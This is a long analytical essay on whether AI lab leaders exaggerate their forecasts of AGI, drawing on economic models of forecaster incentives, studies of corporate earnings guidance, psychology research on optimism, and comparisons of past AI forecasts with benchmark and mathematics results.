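The second forecaster is cautious in order to appear to have accurate private evidence. Listeners who assume that forecasts are honest can infer the private evidence behind each one. Once the outcome is known, they will be most impressed by someone whose evidence was close to it. The forecaster's best guess is 7 years, so the forecaster wants listeners to think that the private evidence pointed to 7. An honest person whose evidence pointed to 7 would forecast 8.5 years, so the forecaster says 8.5. This reduces the weight on the real evidence from *w* to *w*².

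Listeners may eventually realise that forecasters lean towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then stop leaning that way but become less precise. In one version of their model, the forecaster can usefully say only "high" or "low".

A contest has the opposite effect. If many people forecast something close to 10 years and are right, they have to share the credit, so someone who correctly forecasts an unusual date gets more of it. This gives forecasters an incentive to move a little further from the consensus than the evidence justifies. Ottaviani and Sørensen noted that recent studies of real economic forecasters had found strong exaggeration, consistent with the contest model.

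Public forecasts of AGI look more like a contest than a careful examination of everyone's evidence. People will remember who named the right year, and few will check how sensible the other forecasts were at the time. But both models assume that the audience eventually sees the outcome, and long-range forecasters can wait years for one. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss earlier work by Prendergast and Stole in which an audience judges people's ability without seeing the outcome. Those people tend to exaggerate, because experts with good evidence move further from the consensus than others do, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of expertise.

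Great uncertainty can also make forecasters more honest. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, forecasters without a shared starting estimate have no consensus to move towards or away from, and so no reason to misreport. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who wanted to seem well informed told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. People disagree far more about when transformative AI will arrive than about next quarter's economic growth, so concern for reputation may distort long-range AI forecasts less than the simple argument suggests.

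Labs also have concerns besides reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately left out forecasters who gain from their listeners' decisions, and assumed that forecasters could not affect the outcome. Their models probably describe independent forecasters better than they describe Altman or Amodei, who benefit if investors act on what they say and are also building what they are forecasting.

### What company forecasts show

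Labs have made too few long-range forecasts for researchers to test these ideas statistically. Ordinary company forecasts provide much more data, because a company that forecasts its earnings must later publish an audited figure.

*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) covers 955 forecasts that 600 US companies made between 1996 and 2000. Each was the company's first forecast of its earnings per share for that year, issued on average 191 days before the year ended. The paper counts a forecast as optimistic if it was higher than the earnings the company later reported.

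Rogers and Stocken wanted to know whether companies took advantage of investors' difficulty in spotting bias. A forecast that misses badly looks suspicious when earnings are stable, but it could easily be bad luck when they are volatile. Rogers and Stocken therefore built an index of how hard each company's earnings were to predict from five indicators, including how much stock analysts disagreed and how widely the analysts' past errors had varied. They estimated each company's financial distress with a standard formula for predicting bankruptcy.

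Distressed companies issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones when bias was hard to detect. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (the *t*-statistic was almost 9, and the usual threshold is about 2). Forecasts for more distant results were also more optimistic. This is roughly what someone suspicious of the labs would expect, since managers with a strong reason to encourage investors did so when they were unlikely to be caught. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one of the study's main conclusions was that managers were less likely to manipulate forecasts if they expected to be exposed.

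But companies in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales, were more pessimistic when bias was hard to detect. Rogers and Stocken attributed this to such companies often being very profitable and not wanting to attract competitors. A frontier lab is a bit like both the companies that exaggerated and those that understated, since it needs a great deal of outside money and has only a few serious rivals.

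The study's measure of detection also has a weakness. Earnings that are hard for investors to check are also hard for managers to predict, so the manager of a struggling company may honestly expect things to improve soon. Rogers and Stocken can show that the optimism follows a pattern, but not that anyone was lying. In the published article, Rogers and Stocken (2005) added two more incentives, the threat of lawsuits and managers' trading in their own companies' shares.

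Investors were only partly misled. When a forecast was better than analysts expected, they immediately allowed for the likely bias in pricing the shares. When it was worse, they at first took it at face value, apparently because people assume that nobody would make up bad news. The bad news was no less biased on average, and share prices adjusted for the bias over the following weeks.

The risk of being exposed deters false forecasts only if exposure also hurts the forecaster. Rogers and Stocken mention the "liar's discount", traders' name for the lower share price a company suffers once analysts stop trusting its managers, and US law can punish managers who knowingly issue false forecasts. Private labs have no public share price that could fall overnight. Musk has renewed his forecast of AI smarter than any person each time the deadline approached, and he still gets an audience at Davos.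 The argument's second premise, that exposure hurts, is weaker for people whom others will listen to even after their forecasts fail.

Privately owned companies may be a better comparison for most labs. IESE Insight described a study by Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand that also found predictable biases in multi-year forecasts by venture-backed private US companies. Venture capitalists can eventually compare a sales forecast with actual sales, but no audit will establish whether a lab has reached AGI.

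A second study, *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004), found that companies can gain from keeping expectations low as well as from raising them. It used 53,653 quarterly results from 1984 to 2001 to track how stock analysts' forecasts for each quarter changed as the announcement approached. These analysts depend on company managers for much of their information.

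Analysts typically started with forecasts that were too high and then lowered them. During the 1990s, they began to lower them so far that the typical final forecast was about a cent per share too low, which let the company report better earnings than expected. Richardson and colleagues suspected that managers were encouraging this to get a good price for their own shares, which they usually sold just after announcing results. So they looked at what directors and senior managers did in the 20 trading days after each announcement.

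Companies had met or beaten analysts' final forecast 66% of the time when these insiders then sold more shares than they bought, and 54% of the time otherwise. Insiders might sell because of real good news, so the researchers also looked only at quarters in which analysts' first forecast had been too high. Analysts lowered that forecast enough for the company to meet or beat it in 27% of the quarters before insiders sold and 21% of the others. The difference is modest, and the researchers could not observe what managers told analysts, but it fits their suspicion. Low final forecasts were also more common when a company was about to issue new shares.

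If labs managed expectations the way listed companies do, they would make grand claims about 2030 and modest ones about next month. The modesty would make the next launch look better, so it would not be a sign of honesty. Altman did something like this when he presented GPT-4.5 as a stopgap and promised more from GPT-5. But the night before GPT-5 came out, he posted a picture of the Death Star, which was likely to raise expectations. Labs probably have less to gain from low expectations than listed companies do, because their models have no official forecast to beat. This could change if more labs go public, as Anthropic has filed to do.

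### Forecasts that help themselves come true

This report has so far treated an exaggeration as a claim that goes beyond the facts, but some claims about technology change the facts. Sociologists have studied this for decades under the name "the sociology of expectations", the subject of the journal editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

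Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Engineers say that a technology could do something, funders give them money to make it happen, and the engineers then have to deliver it. His examples included the worldwide race for high-definition television, in which each competitor's plans gave the others a reason to hurry. Van Lente and his colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by Nerlich (2017), that expectations attract allies such as investors and regulators and help in "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

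OpenAI's research intern began as a goal that Altman said the company might miss, and became a deadline that OpenAI announced it had met. It is impossible to know whether the company would have reached the goal as quickly without announcing it publicly, but the deadline can't have made the work less urgent.

Honesty is harder to define when a forecast can affect the outcome. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 if investors are skeptical, and a 60% chance if they are enthusiastic, because enthusiastic investors pay for more chips. A lab would be right to forecast 30% if that left investors skeptical, or 60% if that made them enthusiastic. Neither forecast would be an exaggeration, but a lab that wants money will naturally prefer the second.

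The example works only if a lack of money is holding progress back. More chips may well speed up model training, but they won't make cells grow faster in a laboratory, as Amodei acknowledged in his essay. So a lab's claims can speed up the arrival of AGI more easily than the arrival of its benefits.

The cheap talk model leaves out the obligations that labs take on when they make long-range claims. A lab that has raised billions of dollars on a promise has investors who want to see progress, and staff and customers who have planned around that promise. This should make labs more careful about promising things they know they can't deliver, even if the promised date is far off.

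Labs may be able to excuse a failed prediction, however. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observed that when a technology disappoints, the people who promised it tend to blame a lack of resources or support, such as too little money, too much legislation, or a society that wasn't ready. In 2030, a lab could say any of these things about AGI, and it might be correct. Investors would then have to guess what would have happened with more money, and some would probably provide it.

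### Are warnings of danger marketing?

The incentives described so far mostly concern good news, but lab leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic. Critics often call this marketing. They argue that if a company says its product might be powerful enough to end the world, customers and investors may conclude that it can certainly automate office work.

The charge came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Amodei said he mostly agreed, and four days later, on September 12, he published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him.

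Warnings attract attention. Audétat (2022) asked in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* why pessimistic stories about AI did so well in the media. Shultz pointed out that Coxon's posts and a mathematical breakthrough drew attention away from two unflattering reports released at about the same time, one about AI companies' military contracts and another alleging that Anthropic was monitoring activists who opposed it. Labs can benefit from such distractions even if nobody planned them.

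One reply is that companies rarely advertise by telling officials that their products might kill everyone, because such warnings invite regulation. Anthropic has gone further and asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passes a strict federal law.

This reply is good but incomplete. Large labs can afford lawyers and safety tests that a smaller rival could not, so some rules would help them. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also preserve the leaders' positions. Each of the four men would benefit if the other three slowed down, and each can agree in public that everybody should without giving anything up. Coxon gave up a job to deliver the warning, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is also better evidence of sincerity than Altman's post, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell.

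Another reply is that some of these leaders were worried before they had AI companies to promote, so they can't have invented the worry to sell their products. Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, more than a year before he helped found OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

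Their early statements don't rule out that commercial interests have influenced them since. A person can sincerely believe in a danger and still choose when to mention it and how vividly. There is also a selection effect, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to start an AI company, and investors are more likely to back the founders who sound most convinced. So the leaders of the biggest labs could all be sincere and still, as a group, expect more from AI than the evidence justifies.

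Some of the warnings make poor advertising. After Coxon resigned, another Anthropic researcher publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Shultz quoted the researcher as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A marketing department might welcome the first claim because it makes the technology sound powerful, but would surely have cut the admission that the company does not know how to make its future products safe.

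Still, the investors in Rogers and Stocken's study were wrong to assume that bad news must be unbiased, and readers of AI warnings could make the same mistake. The opposite mistake is to assume that a warning must be false because it helps the person who gives it. Samrat X and Sharma concluded that the leaders may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still be dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

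## Why honest forecasters would also speak differently

Some of the difference between how labs talk about their next models and about transformative AI would remain even if nobody at a lab ever exaggerated. A lab has tested its next model and can publish the scores, but nobody has built AI that could transform science, so the lab can offer only a range of years for it. A lab's mistaken forecasts don't prove that it exaggerated either, because people can be badly wrong about the future without meaning to mislead anyone.

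### How a lab's knowledge runs out

A lab can measure a model that has finished training. While a model is still training, engineers can test partly trained versions and estimate how good the finished one will be. For later models, a lab may know little more than how much computing power it will have. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so a lab should have a fair idea of its computing power about that far ahead, but can only extrapolate beyond that.

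A lab therefore has less excuse for being wrong about a model its staff have used for weeks than for being wrong about 2030. Weil could have asked Bloom what "open" meant before announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but nobody could have told him when AGI would arrive.

Extrapolation soon becomes imprecise. Suppose some measure of AI's capability doubles at a steady rate, but a lab can't tell whether it doubles every four months or every eight. Reaching *L* times today's level takes log₂ *L* doublings, so the wait is log₂ *L* times the doubling time.

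| Level needed, compared with today's | Doublings | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 4 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 256 times | 8 | 32 months | 64 months |

The two rates give dates four months apart for the nearest level, but almost three years apart for the furthest. Someone who forecasts transformative AI also has to guess what level it requires. If that is between 16 and 256 times today's, the wait could be anything from 16 to 64 months. In December 2026, an honest forecaster who accepted these assumptions would have to say "between April 2028 and April 2032", and would need an even wider range to allow for the doubling time changing.

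Today's level of ability is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of nearly four doublings, which would take about 15 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one. This error is the same size whether the target is near or far, so it matters proportionally more for short forecasts. A lab can mostly avoid it by forecasting a score on a particular benchmark instead of a general level of ability.

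Honest uncertainty explains why a lab would give a wide range for transformative AI, but not why it would give no probability. A forecaster can attach a probability to a wide range as easily as to a narrow one, and Amodei did so on Patel's podcast. Honest uncertainty also doesn't explain why labs habitually name only the earliest date. The forecaster above has no more reason to mention April 2028 than April 2032, except perhaps when warning people who need to be ready for the earlier date.

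### Waiting for the marks

A forecaster who is uncertain about the doubling time can err in either direction, so that uncertainty doesn't make a forecast optimistic. But psychologists have found that people tend to expect good results while the outcome is far off and lower their expectations as it approaches.

The best-known evidence is from three studies by James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez, published in 1996. In one, college students estimated the salary they would earn in their first full-time job, first three months before the seniors graduated and again a few weeks before. Only seniors lowered their estimates, and according to the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996), only the seniors looking for work did so.

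In the exam studies, students predicted their score a month ahead, after taking the exam, shortly before the professor returned the papers, and as the professor called out their names. The first predictions were too high, the middle ones were fairly realistic, and the last were significantly below the scores students had earned.

The seniors and the exam takers may have lowered their forecasts for different reasons. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006) distinguishes between responding to new information and bracing for disappointment. Seniors on the job market were learning what employers paid, and their second estimates were more accurate than their first. Students about to hear their exam results had no new information, and their final predictions were less accurate than their previous ones. Labs' late claims should therefore be their most accurate if labs mainly learn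 as a launch approaches, but too modest if they brace for disappointment.

Bracing seems to be common but small. In *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations*, researchers asked 625 chemistry students just after each exam what mark they expected, and asked again two to four days later, immediately before they saw the result. Expectations fell by 2.7 points out of 100 on average. Students lowered them 43% of the time, raised them 12% of the time and left them unchanged the rest of the time. The study didn't measure any fall before the exam.

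Past disappointment was the best predictor of bracing. Students lowered their next expectation by about 1.2 points more for every 10 points they had fallen short of their expectation on the previous exam. A lab that behaved like this would be especially careful after a disappointing launch. OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern very well. A year after GPT-5's bumpy reception, it introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, although it had released several other models in between.

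People also lower their expectations before news other than exam results. In 2013, Kate Sweeny and Zlatan Krizan reviewed research on this decline. One of the studies they covered, according to PsyBlog's *The Sobering Up Effect*, found that people who had taken a medical test were more optimistic when the results were four weeks away than when they were minutes away. Jarrett (2017) described nine studies by Sweeny and Angelica Falkenstein in which natural optimists braced for bad news as much as pessimists did.

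The timing of feedback may also affect performance. In an experiment reported by Time magazine, students who expected their scores soonest finished around the 60th percentile on average, and those who expected them latest finished around the 40th. Students who had declined to take part averaged the 50th. The students with the longest wait were also more likely to predict very high marks, which they seldom earned. So predictions about a distant test may be inflated partly because people prepare less for it.

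### Abstract futures and late projects

Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, might explain why long-range claims are vague. On this theory, people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones. They would think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but if the wedding were tomorrow, they would think about what to wear and how to get there. Similarly, an executive might think about curing disease when imagining AGI, but about the price per million tokens when preparing for next week's launch.

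The theory did badly in a recent large test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of Liberman and Trope's original 1998 experiments with 2,941 people. Participants imagined doing everyday things, such as making a list, either tomorrow or next year. They then chose between an abstract description of the purpose (getting organized) and a description of the action (writing things down). Over 19 such choices, people who imagined next year picked the abstract description an average of only 0.32 more times than those who imagined tomorrow.

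This is an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. If you took one person at random from each group, the one thinking about next year would give the more abstract answers about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% under the original effect. People from the project's other three experiments rated next year as feeling much further away than tomorrow, so the instructions probably did create a sense of distance.

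*The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg and colleagues, 2015) combined many earlier experiments and found a medium-sized effect, but a later reanalysis that corrected for publication bias put it near zero. Defenders of the theory object that the new project included many inattentive participants, and 17% of people across its four experiments did fail a comprehension check. But Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, had also found a much smaller effect than the original. A simpler explanation for labs' vagueness about the distant future is that many of the details, such as the price of a model nobody has designed, don't exist yet.

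The planning fallacy is more relevant to the dates labs give. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have overrun, because they focus on their plan for the current one. As Carroll and colleagues put it, "plans are plans for success not failure". Musk may have sincerely made this mistake with his dates for Grok 5, and with his forecasts of AI smarter than any human, which he has predicted to be about a year away since 2024.

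The planning fallacy affects both near and distant dates, but it makes forecasts of distant dates miss by more time. If every stage of a lab's projects takes 50% longer than planned, a release due in two months will be a month late and a research program due in six years will be three years late. Observers would think the lab was roughly right about its launches and badly wrong about AGI, even though it had underestimated both by the same proportion.

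### From students to executives

Unlike students waiting for an exam result, a lab usually knows its benchmark scores before it announces them. It doesn't yet know how customers will react, so we would expect executives to brace for disappointment there. But the Death Star picture that Altman posted before GPT-5's launch doesn't look like an attempt to avoid disappointment.

Some of the conditions that Carroll and colleagues identified do apply to labs. People stay optimistic longer when they think they can control the outcome, and someone building AGI has more reason to think so than someone who has already handed in an exam. People also make less optimistic predictions when they know somebody will check them, partly because they think harder about what could go wrong. That caution is honest, but the prospect of being checked also deters strategic exaggeration, so a lab whose claims become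 more careful before a launch could be thinking harder or merely avoiding getting caught.

The closest evidence about companies is just as ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues included corporate earnings among the predictions that fall as the result approaches. Richardson and colleagues studied the same kind of fall in stock analysts' earnings forecasts and suspected that managers encouraged it to help their own share sales. Both explanations could be right, for different companies or even for the same one.

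The student research makes it plausible that sincere executives would be more optimistic about 2030 than about next month. It can't show how much more, because a drop of 2.7 points in the days before students receive a chemistry mark can't be converted into years of error about AGI. An executive's public forecast is also the work of many people, including some whose job is to decide how it will sound.

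### Telling honest error from strategy

A mistaken forecast looks much the same from outside whether or not the lab believed it. Other evidence could help to separate the two:

| What to look at | Suggests honest error | Suggests strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts | They match the public ones | They give later dates or lower probabilities |
| Different audiences | Investors and regulators hear the same forecast | Each hears the one that suits the lab |
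| Timing | Optimism doesn't depend on the lab's finances | Optimism rises when the lab needs money |
| Spending | The lab risks its own money on the forecast | The lab plans for slower progress |
| Staff | They agree with the executives in confidence | They are privately more skeptical |

The timing of a lab's forecasts is especially useful for distinguishing the planning fallacy from salesmanship. Both produce dates that are too early, but the planning fallacy should do so whether or not the lab is raising money. Nobody has yet collected enough dated forecasts from labs to test this properly.

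There is a little evidence about labs' private views. In its private risk report in August, Anthropic gave more weight than in the public version to the possibility that AI had more than doubled the speed of its research. If the company was slanting the public version, it was understating progress rather than hyping it. But this was an estimate of what AI was already doing, and a lab might treat a forecast differently.

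The fullest answer an executive has given to the charge concerns spending. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's spending plans were cautious compared with those of the largest technology companies. Patel asked Amodei how this fit with his expectation of a "country of geniuses" in a data center within a few years, which ought to be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei replied with rough figures. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. But if he did and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion.

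He was also more confident about the technology than about the revenue. He had a hunch that the geniuses would arrive in a year or two, but thought the trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. So a lab could sincerely expect powerful AI soon and still decline to risk the company on a guess about when customers would pay for it.

This is a good answer. Even a company that was 90% sure of $1 trillion in revenue would run a 10% risk of ruin by spending as if it were certain, and most boards would refuse. But a company that was only 20% sure would hold back for the same reason, so Anthropic's caution is poor evidence of what Amodei privately believes. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, judged that Anthropic's actions did not fully reflect its optimism, but that a company growing so fast needed some caution.

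Patel also objected that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028, when a company about to acquire a country of geniuses would surely want to reinvest everything. Amodei answered that a company in this business mostly makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because it must order computing power long before it knows how much customers will want. He called the 2028 plan Anthropic's attempt to do the best it could with investors under great uncertainty.

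Patel suggested that Amodei's position was compatible with thinking that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected this and said it was hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. This is some evidence that he was sincere, because revenue is easy to check and he could have defended his spending without a forecast.

Heavy spending would be better evidence that a lab believes its forecasts, provided the people making them stand to lose the money, but much of it belongs to investors. A lab may also buy chips because it can't meet demand for its current models, whatever it believes about AGI.

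Staff views are harder to find. Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence, evidently regarded it as a real prospect, as did the Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Neither was trying to sell a model. But people who expect superintelligence are more likely to join these companies, and those who speak out may feel more strongly than their colleagues. Someone could anonymously poll researchers at each lab on the probability of powerful AI by a fixed date. In February 2026, Amodei was saying about 50% for the next one to three years. If Anthropic's staff had typically said 20% then, his figure would look more like salesmanship, but if they had said 60%, the simplest explanation would be that he meant it.

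## How accurate the labs have been

Polling a lab's staff could show whether its executives believe their forecasts, but not whether the forecasts are accurate. By late 2026 enough of the predicted dates had passed for people to start checking, and they reached very different conclusions. One public tally found that four out of five prominent AI predictions had failed, while a longer comparison found that almost everyone except the labs' leaders had expected too little progress.

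In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Mostly only lab leaders expected too much, and only by a little. When they said something would happen in six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

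That rule suits some of the leaders' claims. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that Amodei's forecast about code had come true on time even at his own company, but the forecast looks reasonable for the labs if he gets 18 months instead of six. The rule is harder to apply to more distant forecasts, because tripling the wait and adding a year to it no longer give the same date. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI looked about two years ahead, so tripling gives early 2031 and adding a year gives early 2028. Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Adding a year gives him until the end of 2026, and tripling gives him until the middle of 2029.

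### Benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to compare, because everyone is predicting the same quantity. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. A year later, Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
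|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. The respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and much too low only on Cybench and OSWorld. Some respondents had help because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its reported FrontierMath score raised the starting point from 2% to 24%.

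Epoch suggested that the forecasts for Cybench missed because many respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would bring more scrutiny. The scores came out anyway. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Epoch thought respondents had again given too much weight to OpenAI's incentive to play down the danger, but that their main mistake was underestimating how much AI could help an amateur.

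AI Digest's respondents were not typical. It had recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, nearly three quarters claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a more conventional panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected much less. It regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI passed that score before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, answering at least seven months before Todd, had expected a higher score for 2025 than he expected for 2026.

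LEAP's more recent forecasts were little better. In a wave from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast METR's year-end time horizon for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, instead of half the time. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the wave began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

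Forecasters with excellent records have made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey. In January 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of about five hours half the time, she forecast that this would rise to about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours on METR's noisy estimate. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

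Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate of the previous year or fall back to the older trend, so he often guessed halfway between them. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see the rise from 2% to 4% as very small and expect the next one to be very small too.

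A habit of expecting little change may also have hurt superforecasters' predictions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 settled questions from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Individual forecasters, expert or otherwise, failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving figures. Expecting little change is sensible on such questions but would lead to large errors on AI benchmarks. The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and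 QuALITY.

The accuracy of benchmark forecasts has not yet shown who is right about transformative AI. Epoch split AI Digest's respondents into those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Forecasters who expect the same scores next year may also differ on how much those scores matter.

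### Mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a mathematics problem of the kind that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reported.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported on a larger survey of this kind, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey with what had happened since, and some of the forecasts were fairly accurate. It found that AI became good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, exactly when researchers expected, but learned to explain its moves in a computer game in 2022, four years earlier than they expected.

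In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd wrote that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. He added that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late.

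The solution came less than two years after a survey whose median date was three decades away. That is hard to explain as bad luck, although one event before a median date doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

LEAP's panelists had more recent information and did somewhat better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank staff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. OpenAI published its solution about a year after the experts answered. Todd himself had forecast a 7% chance by December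 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

Murphy and colleagues observed that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In mathematics, at least, the leaders turned out to be closer than the panel, though in 2025 a reader could have taken the gap as a sign that they were exaggerating. Altman's forecast of "novel insights" by the end of 2026 came true, though a fairly minor result would have been enough.

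OpenAI itself then underestimated how fast AI would progress. In November 2025 the company wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and that it was "pretty confident" of having systems that could make "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond. The forecast appears in jessicata's yearly collection of graded AI predictions on the forum LessWrong. Six months later OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a significant discovery that came at least a year and a half earlier than the company had forecast.

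OpenAI's forecast underestimated its unreleased models, even though the company knew more about them than any outside panel did, so labs do not always exaggerate. OpenAI may have been cautious because it had just had to retract the claim about ten Erdős problems, or it may have preferred a target it was sure to beat, as listed companies sometimes do with their earnings.

Eric Schmidt, a well-known optimist and former chief executive of Google, did foresee the year's results. He predicted in 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

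### AI at work

A model that can solve a famous problem may still be unreliable at an ordinary job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI. He looked at the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the scenario or the METR trend implied.

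A gap of 33 times means that a model that should manage a week's work, according to the benchmark, is reliable for a little over an hour in the office. Part of the gap arises because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, while real requests often have neither. An agent may fail at a real request because the person asking left something out. Naam's title goes a bit far, because METR's chart could be right about the tasks METR uses and still be a poor guide to when AI will replace a researcher. But many of the labs' long-range claims are about replacing researchers and office workers, and for those Naam's comparison is more relevant than the benchmark.

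People are nevertheless using AI more than forecasters expected. Todd reported that most forecasts had AI assisting with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The benchmark trends, however, suggested that AI would work more independently than it has. An executive who says that AI will "join the workforce" could mean that people will use it in their work or that it will work independently.

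### Revenue and the economy

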